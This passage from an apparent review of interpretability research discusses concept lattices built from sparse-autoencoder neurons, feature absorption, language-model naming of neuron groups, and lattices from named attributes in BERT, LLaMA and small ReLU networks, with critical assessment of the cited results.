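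A separate neuron for the prefix can preserve the nesting. For example, a larger Top-K SAE has a neuron that is active on 331 training tokens. Nearly half of these tokens start with "sw", and 72% lie in the node of s.

Part of the trouble comes from representing each concept by one neuron. The table of combined concepts shows that intersecting the node for a first letter with the node for a second letter almost never gives a good match for the prefix, even though the meet of the nodes for t and w would be a natural place for "tw". The human hierarchy is also better preserved if one looks only at the larger concept's node. When a letter has a usable node, the tokens of its prefixes lie in that node 96% of the time.

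Grandien and colleagues also found little depth in the hierarchies they built from SAEs trained on images. Of the six types of SAE they tested, four produced mostly two-level hierarchies and one usually produced no hierarchy. The sixth, which was trained with several nested levels of sparsity at once, produced hierarchies with a maximum depth of between five and six levels on average.

### Feature absorption

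A neuron for a general concept may be inactive on some examples of that concept because a more specific neuron is active in its place. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. In one SAE, they found a neuron that seemed to detect words starting with s, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a neuron specific to that word was active.

This can happen because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active neurons. The SAE could represent "short" with two active neurons, one for the word and one for its first letter. But "short" always starts with s, so the decoder can add the direction for s to the output of the "short" neuron. The SAE then reconstructs the activations equally well with one active neuron.

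Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial example with four features and four SAE neurons. When the features occurred independently, each neuron learned one feature. When one feature occurred only together with another, the neuron for the more general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific neuron's output contained both features. In the real SAE, they removed the first-letter direction from the "short" neuron's output. Switching the neuron off then no longer had much effect on the model's spelling, so the neuron had been supplying the first letter.

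Absorption leaves systematic gaps in an activation table. The neuron for s has no cross in the row for "short", so under the exact rule it is not in the intent of "short" or of "starts with s". A person who looked only at the tokens that activate the neuron most strongly would not notice the gap.

Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe named its first letter correctly, none of the letter's main neurons was active, and another neuron supplied at least 40% of the direction for that letter. The absorption rate was highest in sparse, wide Top-K SAEs, at 22–32% with 65,000 neurons and an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more.

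In one of their examples, from a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 neurons, the main neuron for "starts with s" misses 682 of the test tokens that start with s, including "stasis" and "STOR". Of these, 486 count as absorbed, 306 of them by a single neuron. That neuron responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. Its concept therefore overlaps with "starts with s" rather than being a subtype of it, and the SAE uses the "st" neuron on the tokens where the two overlap.

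Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing neurons in 31 of the SAEs. None lay below its letter's main neuron, and in 99.99% of cases the main neuron did not lie below the absorbing one either. They infer that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts, not a child concept inside its parent.

The count is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because absorption itself prevents nesting. If a neuron responds only to "short" and the main neuron for s is always inactive on that word, their regions don't overlap. The lattice then places neither below the other, even though "short" starts with s. The tokens are better evidence. In the six Top-K SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing neurons' tokens begin with a different letter. Many of these neurons respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

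Whether a specific neuron replaces a general one also depends on how many neurons can be active at once (the L0). In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 neurons and an L0 of 40, the main, general neuron for a letter was active 41% of the time that a more specific neuron was. At an L0 of 160 this rose to 91%, so the specific neurons were mostly nested inside the general one. At an L0 of 640 it reached 99%, but the main neuron was also less selective: on average, there were nearly nine letters for which it was active on at least half of the tokens.

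In Top-K SAEs, the main neuron often had no cross for a token only because other neurons scored higher. With K at 20, it still had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where a specific neuron was active but the main one was not.

Only some missing crosses indicate absorption: 19% of the tokens missing from the letters' nodes counted as absorbed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives related evidence. When an added adjective makes a prompt more specific, some SAE neurons stop being active. This looks like absorption, but the pattern is broadly the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. That suggests absorption isn't the main cause.

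*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from a different research group, also uses the term, but with a nearly opposite meaning. There it refers to a shared neuron that replaces several specific ones, such as a neuron for fruit that stands in for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k specific concepts are present, each active neuron adds a penalty of λ, and leaving out the distinctive part of one concept adds an error of α². The total loss is kλ with separate neurons and λ + kα² with one shared neuron, so the shared neuron gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). When only one specific concept is present, the specific neuron always gives the lower loss, because it has the same penalty and leaves no error. A single word such as "short" is closer to this case.

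### What the lattice adds

Zhang and colleagues conclude that formal concept analysis "organizes rather than measures". All their results are counts of overlaps between sets of tokens, and the lattice detects absorption no better than those counts do. One simple count is the number of the letter's tokens on which a specific neuron is active and no main neuron is. Across the Top-K SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the measure that uses the probe. For individual neurons, the share of their tokens that start with the letter was enough to rank the absorbing ones well.

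The lattice does help distinguish a concept that has merged with a larger one from a concept that has separated from it. When the researchers instead matched each prefix to the neuron with the best F1, they got small neurons that covered only about 15% of the prefix. In 78–89% of cases, these were unrelated to the neuron for the letter, so the hierarchy seemed to have disappeared. But the lattice's advantage comes from comparing the regions of single neurons, which doesn't require listing all the maximal bicliques.

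All of this evidence comes from one lexical task with isolated tokens, in a small language model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues set the 70% rule and the other thresholds by hand and only partly checked how much the results depend on them. They also added several analyses after seeing the first results, including the count of letters in second place. It is also unclear how much measured absorption varies by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that several of the SAEBench measures were too noisy to separate similar SAEs, but did not audit the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts, which would also be a broader test for the lattice.

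## Naming what the lattice finds by itself

The poor match with letters and word lists shows that SAE neurons rarely group tokens the way people do, but the groups might still make sense in another way. Zhang and colleagues therefore also worked in the opposite direction, starting with sets of tokens that the neurons pick out and asking a language model to describe them. Anyone who uses a lattice to discover new concepts also has to work in this direction, because the lattice's extents come without names.

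The pool includes neurons from all 36 Gemma SAEs, except those active on fewer than 30 training tokens or on more than half of all tokens. Of the remaining 269,580 neurons, 89% matched no letter, prefix, leading space or capital, so the list of spelling concepts has no names for them.

### Describing single neurons

The naming procedure described earlier gives the language model examples from inside and outside a set. Zhang and colleagues chose outside examples that were about as long, as common and as likely to be English as the inside ones, so that a rule such as "short, common words" couldn't score well. The language model can also answer that there is no clear pattern.

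A rule passes if its balanced accuracy on new tokens is at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inside tokens that fit the rule and the share of outside tokens that don't. A rule that fits every token scores 0.5, as does random guessing.

The language model proposed a rule for 79% of the 150 randomly chosen neurons, but only 39 neurons (26%) had a rule that passed when tested on new tokens. Counting untested rules would therefore make about three times as many neurons seem understood. Zhang and colleagues found that a rule usually describes only the core of a neuron.

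A neuron may be meaningful even if its rule fails, because thirty examples may be too few, twenty words may be too short, or isolated tokens may not reveal the neuron's role. A rule can also succeed when the model hasn't learned the concept, since similar tokens can produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. SAEs trained on such a network would provide a useful baseline.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a neuron's place in the lattice has little effect on how easy the neuron is to describe. They compared neurons of similar size, about 3,150 tokens each. The rules passed for 22% of the neurons that lie inside another neuron, 22% of those that contain another, and 7% of those that do neither. The last figure is lower, but each group had only 60 neurons.

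### When one neuron lies inside another

A lattice also orders its concepts, so one can ask whether a narrower neuron's concept is a subtype of the containing neuron's. Zhang and colleagues paired each narrower neuron with the smallest neuron active on at least 70% of the narrower one's tokens. They put all the neurons in one pool, so the two in a pair can come from different SAEs.

For a sample of these pairs, the language model wrote a rule for each neuron. A pair passed if the broader neuron's rule fitted the narrower neuron's tokens and the narrower neuron's rule didn't fit the rest of the broader neuron's tokens. For example, neurons for Reuters and for CNN are both narrower than a neuron for news media.

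| Tokens that activate the broader neuron | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed | Broader rule fits the narrower neuron's tokens | Broader rule fits the broader neuron's other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 40 | 70% | 81% | 35% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% | 54% | 31% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% | 23% | 17% |

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the broader neuron with another of the same size, no pair passed, so size alone does not explain the 70%. But 87% of the narrower neurons lie inside a neuron that is active on more than 10% of tokens, and almost no pairs with such a broad neuron pass. If the rates in the table hold for all pairs, only about 7–12% of narrower neurons represent a kind of what their paired neuron represents.

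Many of the other inclusions may be accidental. A neuron active on just under half of all tokens has about a 2% chance of being active on at least 21 of 30 randomly chosen tokens, which is enough to count as inclusion. If a small neuron is compared with many neurons this wide, it will often fall inside one of them by chance.

The last two columns also show a weakness in the pairs that passed. For the most specific broader neurons, the rule fits 81% of the narrower neuron's tokens but only 35% of the broader neuron's other tokens. So "news media" may be a good name for the part of the neuron that includes Reuters or CNN but a poor one for the rest. The kind-of relation holds between the two names, but less clearly between the two sets of tokens.

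Grandien and colleagues give image examples of how a name can hide such a problem. They built hierarchies from how often one SAE neuron is active when another is. One hierarchy contains birds, with chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also places angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another has a general concept "pool" that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. The SAE was trained on activations from CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, so these images were probably grouped because they share the word. "Pool" would seem a suitable name for all of them, although a billiards table and a swimming pool are not kinds of the same thing.

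Building a hierarchy into the SAE doesn't guarantee a better result. Grandien and colleagues tested one design, H-SAE, that links each general neuron to a fixed group of more specific ones. The general neurons were usually active when their specific neurons were, as intended, but the neurons meant to be specific were often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning.

### Intersections of two neurons

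The closest test of whether maximal bicliques give usable concepts uses pairs of neurons, whose intersections are extents in the lattice. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and had the language model write a rule for each intersection. The rule reached an F1 above 0.7 on new tokens for 37 of them (31%). Almost none of the intersections matched an existing neuron, so searching single neurons would have missed them.

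The language model then judged how the 37 intersections related to their two neurons:

| Relation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| plain conjunction | 14 | names from the ancient world + words for "outdated" = words about ancient times |
| partial | 16 | the intersection captures only part of what the neurons share |
| new | 7 | forms of "add" + verbs of arranging and sorting = verbs for adding, inserting, attaching or deleting |

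The rule for the add-and-sort intersection had an F1 of 0.94. The language model classified the intersection as new because it identified nothing in common between the two neurons. A programmer might disagree, since adding, sorting and deleting are all list operations.

The three categories are less reliable than the F1 scores. The language model classified 38% of the well-described intersections as capturing what the two neurons shared, and 37% of the others. This classification therefore doesn't predict whether a rule for the intersection will work.

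The language model could not describe a pattern in six of the 120 intersections. The neurons in one of these six were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance, so strong co-activation does not guarantee that an intersection is meaningful.

Even the successful rules tend to be too broad, and as with the rule for the letter b, the test sample made them look better than they were. When Zhang and colleagues compared each of the 37 intersections with all the tokens that fitted its rule, the median F1 was only 0.50. On average, 73% of an intersection's tokens fitted its rule, but the intersection contained only 41% of the tokens that fitted the rule. Someone relying on the name would expect the two neurons to be active together on many tokens where they aren't.

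Combining the names of the two neurons works even less well. Requiring a token to fit both neurons' own rules gave an F1 above 0.7 for only 7.5% of the pairs. Naming a lattice therefore takes more work than naming each neuron once and combining the names, because most intersections need their own rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tested differences, meaning the tokens on which one neuron is active and the other isn't. Rules for these sets had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, and only 1–4% reached an F1 above 0.7. In most pairs, the intersection contained the most typical tokens of both neurons and the differences contained the rest. These results are another reason not to add negated columns to an SAE's activation table, since they would create concepts defined by such differences.

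These results don't establish what share of concepts in the whole lattice can be described well. The 120 pairs were chosen because their neurons are active together unusually often, and the 37 well-described intersections had a median of 110 tokens. If a real lattice resembles the random table described earlier, most of its concepts have only two tokens, too few for this test. Larger combinations of neurons might also be easier or harder to describe than pairs.

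The 31% also can't be compared with the 26% for single neurons, because the single neurons were chosen at random and had to meet a different standard. Finding out whether intersections are easier to name would require testing the same neurons alone and in pairs, using the same score.

### Concepts that people have no word for

An extent that nobody can describe may still be a real concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a machine-specific concept as one that may lack a natural human description but is still a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network. It adds that researchers have done little to identify such concepts.

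In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines have many concepts that people have no names for. They suggest that a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised expert players, may have relied on a pattern people hadn't recognised. They also cite work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn a concept that doesn't yet have a name.

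Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume that a machine's concept matches their own. Researchers who call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", for instance, may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment. For a lattice, this would mean giving an extent a new word and defining the word by examples, instead of choosing the nearest English phrase.

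Cammarata argues instead, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. People have a word for that shape, so on this view the mistake was to look for a kind of object. Cammarata also reports that later changes to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data.

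The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and others are sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives further evidence that neurons can look polysemantic because people apply the wrong categories. It examined neurons in the language model GPT-2 that each respond to a particular word. About two thirds of them made little or no distinction between the word's senses. To someone looking only at meanings, a neuron for the written word "bank" would seem to mix rivers with finance, but "the word bank" describes it exactly.

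The choice of inputs matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further work from Goodfire, Cammarata's company, which found that automatically written descriptions can predict when a language model's own neurons are active. It responds that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough to do that.

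If every extent without a good description counts as a concept people have no word for, nothing could show that an extent is noise. The claim that an extent is an unnamed concept needs a test that doesn't depend on already having a name for it.

In one such test, people try to recognise new members of a group without describing it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Researchers could do the same with images inside and outside an extent. If people chose correctly more often than chance, the extent would have a recognisable pattern, even if no one could put it into words.

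Klindt and colleagues automated this test with a measure of image similarity and used it to compare single neurons with combinations of neurons. In an image classifier, the images that most strongly activated a combination were more alike than those that most strongly activated a single neuron, and the result largely held in brain recordings. They call this feature synergy. But their combinations are weighted sums of activations, not intersections, and the improvement was largest for similarity in colour. Their measure also matched human choices only moderately well, and only for the classifier's earlier layers.

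Another option is to test whether a name works for the model, even if it looks wrong to people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Using the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted then produced single-sentence replies. The model's synonyms for the word included "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

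A person checking names by eye would probably have rejected "lack", but the model's own descriptions aren't always right either. The researchers trained new words for seven simple kinds of answer and measured how far each description moved the replies from the model's usual behaviour towards the intended one. Longer descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average, but only 32% for answers that use the word "like" very often. The best single synonyms averaged 39%. The new words were trained to have a known effect, so naming an unknown extent would be harder.

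### Whether the model uses the combination

A good name describes when neurons are active, but not how they affect the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes in its title between a label that names "an activation regime" and one that names "a causal axis". To test whether a label names a causal axis, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

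Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of combinations in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used Gemma-2-2B, the same model as Zhang and colleagues, with SAEs at every layer. For each prompt, they linked SAE neurons in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After removing neurons active on more than 1% of a large body of text, they treated each connected group as a possible unit of meaning.

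For facts about countries, the researchers kept only the part of a group that recurred across prompts. The group for China, for example, contains what the groups from prompts about the country's capital, currency and language have in common. This shared part resembles an intent, although the method also depends on correlations and on the researchers' choice of groups.

They then switched off the groups for what the prompt asked about and strengthened others. If a prompt asks for the capital of China, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should produce "Abuja". Replacing the capitals group with the languages group as well should produce "English". The table shows how often the model gave the expected answer.

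| Task | Subject replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The last column is the most relevant to a lattice. The intent of a meet contains every neuron from both original intents, so strengthening two groups together is similar to activating the intent of their meet. This usually gave the correct answer for the combination when the tasks were about countries. It mostly failed for verbs, where the tasks included finding synonyms and forming the past tense.

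Changing groups of neurons also worked better than changing single neurons. When Deng and colleagues changed only the most influential neuron for each country or relation, the three success rates for countries fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. Part of the groups' advantage may come from acting on several layers at once. The comparison also doesn't test intersections within one layer, which Zhang and colleagues tried to name.

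The published descriptions of these SAE neurons often didn't help find the right groups. None of the groups for prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included neurons described as about Scotland. The researchers had to choose groups partly by switching them off and observing the effect.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* also tested groups of neurons by switching them off, using 53 words with two senses. For one sense, switching off the neurons that preferred it raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on text with that sense and by 0.10 on text with the other. For the other sense, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Switching off random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, and only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than that.

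A similar experiment could test the add-and-sort intersection. Researchers would switch off each neuron separately, then both together, on tokens that activate both. If the neurons contribute independently, the combined effect should be close to the sum of the separate effects. If the combined effect is much larger or smaller than in other pairs that are active together equally often, that would suggest the model uses this combination.

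## Lattices built from named attributes

Finding names for extents after building the lattice is slow and often fails. Some researchers therefore fill the table with attributes that already have names, such as "can fly", so that every intent reads as a list of properties. In the lattices that Zhang and colleagues studied, the node for a letter can contain many extra tokens that start with other letters. A cross in a named column can be wrong, but its intended meaning is clear. However, the lattice can only contain distinctions that somebody thought of in advance.

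### Six animals in two tables

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) illustrates named attributes with six animals. The table below adds three made-up neurons that respond to spelling: n1 is active on four-letter words, n2 on words with an s, and n3 on words with an e.

| Input | flies | hunts | swims | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dove | × | | | × | | × |
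| eagle | × | × | | | | × |
| wolf | | × | | × | | |
| snake | | × | × | | × | × |
| frog | | | × | × | | |
| fish | | | × | × | × | |

The named attributes alone give seven concepts and the neurons alone give eight. Apart from the full set and the empty set, the extents are:

| Columns used | Extents |
|---|---|
| named attributes | {dove, eagle}, {eagle, wolf, snake}, {snake, frog, fish}, {eagle}, {snake} |
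| neurons | {dove, wolf, frog, fish}, {snake, fish}, {dove, eagle, snake}, {fish}, {dove}, {snake} |

Only {snake} is on both lists. A frog has the same named attributes as a fish but activates the same neurons as a wolf. The lattice built from named attributes describes animals and would be the same for any network, whereas the lattice built from neurons depends on the network.

Putting all six columns in one table gives 15 concepts. The animals that activate n2, snakes and fish, both swim, so n2 implies "swims" in this table. Someone naming neurons from background knowledge about animals might call n2 a swimming neuron, although it responds to the letter s.

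### Asking a model to fill in blanks

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, take the crosses from the predictions of BERT, a masked language model trained to predict words hidden in a text. For a table of regions and their official languages, they give BERT a sentence such as "The official language of Belgium is ___" and record the probability it assigns to each language.

Each prompt returns a probability for every word in BERT's vocabulary, so it covers a region's whole row. With 165 regions and three wordings of the sentence, 495 prompts cover all 45 languages. For animals and their behaviours, the blank stands for the animal instead, because "live on land" is not a single word in the vocabulary.

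Xiong and Staab then take either the average or the highest probability over the three wordings. A cell with probability p gets a cross if

(log p − log p_min) / (log p_max − log p_min) > α,

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities in the table. If these are 10^−8 and 1, a threshold α of 0.5 puts a cross wherever p is above 10^−4. The best threshold in their tests was about 0.6. From there the lattice follows in the usual way.

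The first test ranked the possible answers by probability. On regions and languages, BERT-base ranked the correct answer first in 75% of cases, compared with 25% for a baseline that measures how close the two words' activations are in BERT's last layer. On animals and behaviours, BERT-base ranked the correct answer first in only 8% of cases.

The second test checked whether the probabilities identify which objects belong to a concept, that is, which have all of its attributes. The table shows F1 and mean average precision (mAP), which is high when objects that belong rank above those that don't. All scores use the highest probability across the three wordings.

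| Table | Size | Density | Model | F1 (baseline) | mAP (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regions and languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | BERT-large | 0.71 (0.23) | 0.70 (0.03) |
| animals and behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | BERT-large | 0.64 (0.40) | 0.41 (0.40) |
| diseases and symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | BioBERT | 0.61 (0.35) | 0.39 (0.26) |

The result for languages is strong, but the result for animals may be close to chance because so many of the table's cells are filled. If every concept were a single behaviour, always answering yes would give an F1 of about 0.57, and a random ranking would give an mAP of about 0.40. For diseases, the general versions of BERT scored 0.1 or less, and only BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical texts, did reasonably well. The method therefore depends on whether the model was trained on text about the subject.

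The lattice for regions contains a concept for places where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Nobody defined this group beforehand, but its intent already describes it. This is an advantage over SAE neurons, where most intersections need a new rule written by a language model. People still chose the regions, the languages and the relation between them. Xiong and Staab also suggest letting the model generate the lists by alternately filling in the object and the attribute, so people would only have to choose the wording of the sentences.

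They argue that masked language models learn such a table implicitly during training. They prove that a program that counts which objects and attributes occur together would recover the true table, given enough sentences that each state one true pair. This makes the claim plausible, but the proof doesn't cover BERT, and real texts rarely state obvious facts, such as that a tiger lives on land. In any case, the lattice describes BERT's answers, so two models with entirely different neurons would have the same lattice if they gave the same answers.

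### Readable intents, many concepts

Named attributes make each intent readable, but the lattice can still be large. A region has 1.2 official languages on average, so few combinations of languages occur. An animal has about ten of the 25 behaviours, and a random table with the same size and density as the animal table would have about 60,000 concepts.

Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, counted the concepts in three tables whose rows are classes of images:

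| Data | Classes | Attributes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 85 | 64,315 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | about 700 | 1,593 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | about 700 | 915 |

The animal table has the fewest attributes but by far the most concepts. Experts chose its attributes, many of which apply to many species. A language model supplied the attributes for the other two tables, and most of these probably apply to only a few classes each.

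Vemuri and colleagues use these lattices to train a network rather than extracting them from a trained one. Its earlier layers learn to predict the attributes of general concepts, and its later layers those of specific ones. The network classified 91.9% of ImageNet100 images correctly, compared with 88.3% for a standard design that predicts all the attributes at a single layer. Because the designers of such a network assign the attributes to its units, we can't use it to find out which concepts an ordinary network would learn.

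### Attributes as directions

Xiong's lattice representation hypothesis is a claim about a model's activations. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents an attribute as a direction in the space of its activations. Xiong adds a threshold. An object with activations v has attribute m if

v · ℓ_m ≥ τ_m,

where ℓ_m is the direction for the attribute and τ_m its threshold. The objects with one attribute then lie in a half-space, as they do for a ReLU neuron, and the objects with several attributes lie in an intersection of half-spaces.

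The test used five groups of concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The language model GPT-4o proposed the attributes for each group and filled in the table. To represent an object such as "German shepherd", Xiong averaged the last-layer activations over the words in its name and then over its synonyms. The direction for an attribute is

ℓ_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋),

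where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the objects with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ measure how the activations vary within each group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average positions along this direction.

Xiong tested LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives F1 scores in percent for LLaMA. Scores in brackets are for a baseline that uses only averages. The last column shows how well the attributes predict which concepts are kinds of others.

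| Group | Objects | Attributes | Has the attribute? | Is a kind of? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
| plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

The other two models did about as well on attributes. The method beat the baseline everywhere except on the plant hierarchy with Mistral, where it scored 57.1 and the baseline scored 60.5. Larger LLaMA models did only slightly better on physical things but much better on events and cognition.

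These scores show that much of GPT-4o's table can be read from another model's activations, though fitting may account for part of the result. LLaMA's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of events, so some flat boundary could probably separate the events under any labelling. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't say whether or how the test objects were kept separate. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much of the score comes from fitting alone.

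Xiong also proves that the thresholded attributes form a lattice, but any table of crosses gives one, even a table filled at random, so the evidence has to come from the scores. Xiong doesn't list the lattices' concepts, so the experiments don't show how large the lattices are.

#### Meets and joins

In place of crosses, the tests of order use a profile for each concept, which lists its position along every attribute direction, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is a weighted average over the attributes:

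Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns A's position into the degree to which A has the attribute, and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x) is meant to give more weight to attributes that B has strongly. But with 100 attributes, a typical entry in a profile of length 1 is about 0.1 or −0.1. The weights are about 0.74 for an attribute that B has and 0.64 for one it lacks, so the two count almost equally.

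Xiong computes the meet of two concepts by taking the lower of their two values for each attribute, and the join by taking the higher. This looks reversed, since a meet requires all the attributes of both concepts. Suppose "bird" has the profile (1, 0) for flying and hunting, and "predator" has (0, 1). Their meet, "bird of prey", should have both attributes, giving the profile (1, 1), but taking the lower values gives (0, 0).

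The published examples are mixed. For dog and wolf, the terms closest to the join include "canine" and "predator", which fit both animals. For horse and zebra, the terms closest to the meet include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", none of which is a kind of zebra.

In a larger test, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts from each group and ranked candidates for their meet and join. The method beat both baselines, but the pairs had to share a descendant in WordNet. The animal hierarchy has 7,473 links for 7,342 objects, so it is nearly a tree, and in a tree two concepts share a descendant only if one lies below the other. So most pairs were probably like dog and beagle, where the join is the broader of the two.

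#### Whose attributes they are

Unlike the fill-in-the-blank method, Xiong's method uses the model's internal activations, but it fits directions to GPT-4o's labels rather than finding the model's own units. A good fit shows only that the activations contain the information. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction used to read a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that represents it, although the two must line up closely if both vectors have length close to 1. Xiong doesn't test whether changing activations along the fitted directions changes the model's output accordingly.

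### Logic from a small network

In *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, Schmitt (2026) starts from a network's weights. The network must be small, with one layer of ReLU nodes and a single output, and its inputs must be combinations of named attributes. Two attributes a and b, each with a value between 0 and 1, give four inputs: (1 − a)(1 − b) for neither, (1 − a)b for only b, a(1 − b) for only a, and ab for both.

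Each ReLU node is either on or off for a given input. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off nodes form a cell, and within a cell the network just multiplies each combination by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Schmitt rounds the weights to whole numbers and writes them in binary. With two bits, one of Schmitt's examples looks like this:

| Combination | Weight | Rounded | Bit worth 2 | Bit worth 1 |
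|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −8 | 0 | | |
| only b | 3 | 3 | × | × |
| only a | 6 | 3 | × | × |
| both | 2 | 2 | × | |

Stacking these tables for all the cells gives a three-dimensional table of cells, combinations and bits. A triadic concept is a box full of crosses in this table that can't be enlarged in any direction. Schmitt generates a limited number of such boxes, picks the one that contributes most to the weights, deletes its crosses and repeats until no crosses are left.

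In the example, the first box covers "only a" and "only b" with both bits, and the second covers the one remaining cross. The network's score is therefore about 3 × (exactly one of a and b) + 2 × (both). For a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 this gives 3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38, and for a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 it gives 2.1. The original scores were 3.1 and 1.1, with a threshold of 2. The threshold after rounding is 2.36, so the first score is still above it and the second still below, and both decisions stay the same. Schmitt draws each box as a logic tree that branches on one attribute at a time.

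The main experiment predicts whether a person will donate blood, using data on 356 people. The network has four attributes, 16 inputs and five ReLU nodes, and it is right 74% of the time. With seven bits, the three-dimensional table has only 560 positions, and the accuracy after rounding is still 74%. Five cells contain 305 of the people. Four concepts cover these five cells, and each is right for 70–72% of the people in the cells it covers.

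Even at this size, not all the concepts are readable. One describes people who donated recently and often, gave a lot in total, and first donated not long ago. Another covers 12 of the 16 combinations, and Schmitt calls its tree hard to interpret. The choice of attributes adds to the difficulty, because every donation in this data set is the same size. The number of donations and the total amount of blood therefore carry the same information, yet some branches require one to be high and the other low.

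This method stays closest of the three to what the network computes, because it uses the network's own weights and cells and only the rounding is approximate. But it works only because the network was designed for it. The number of inputs doubles with each attribute, so 20 attributes would need more than a million inputs. An earlier version of the method, used to classify banknotes in *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (2024), has the same limit.
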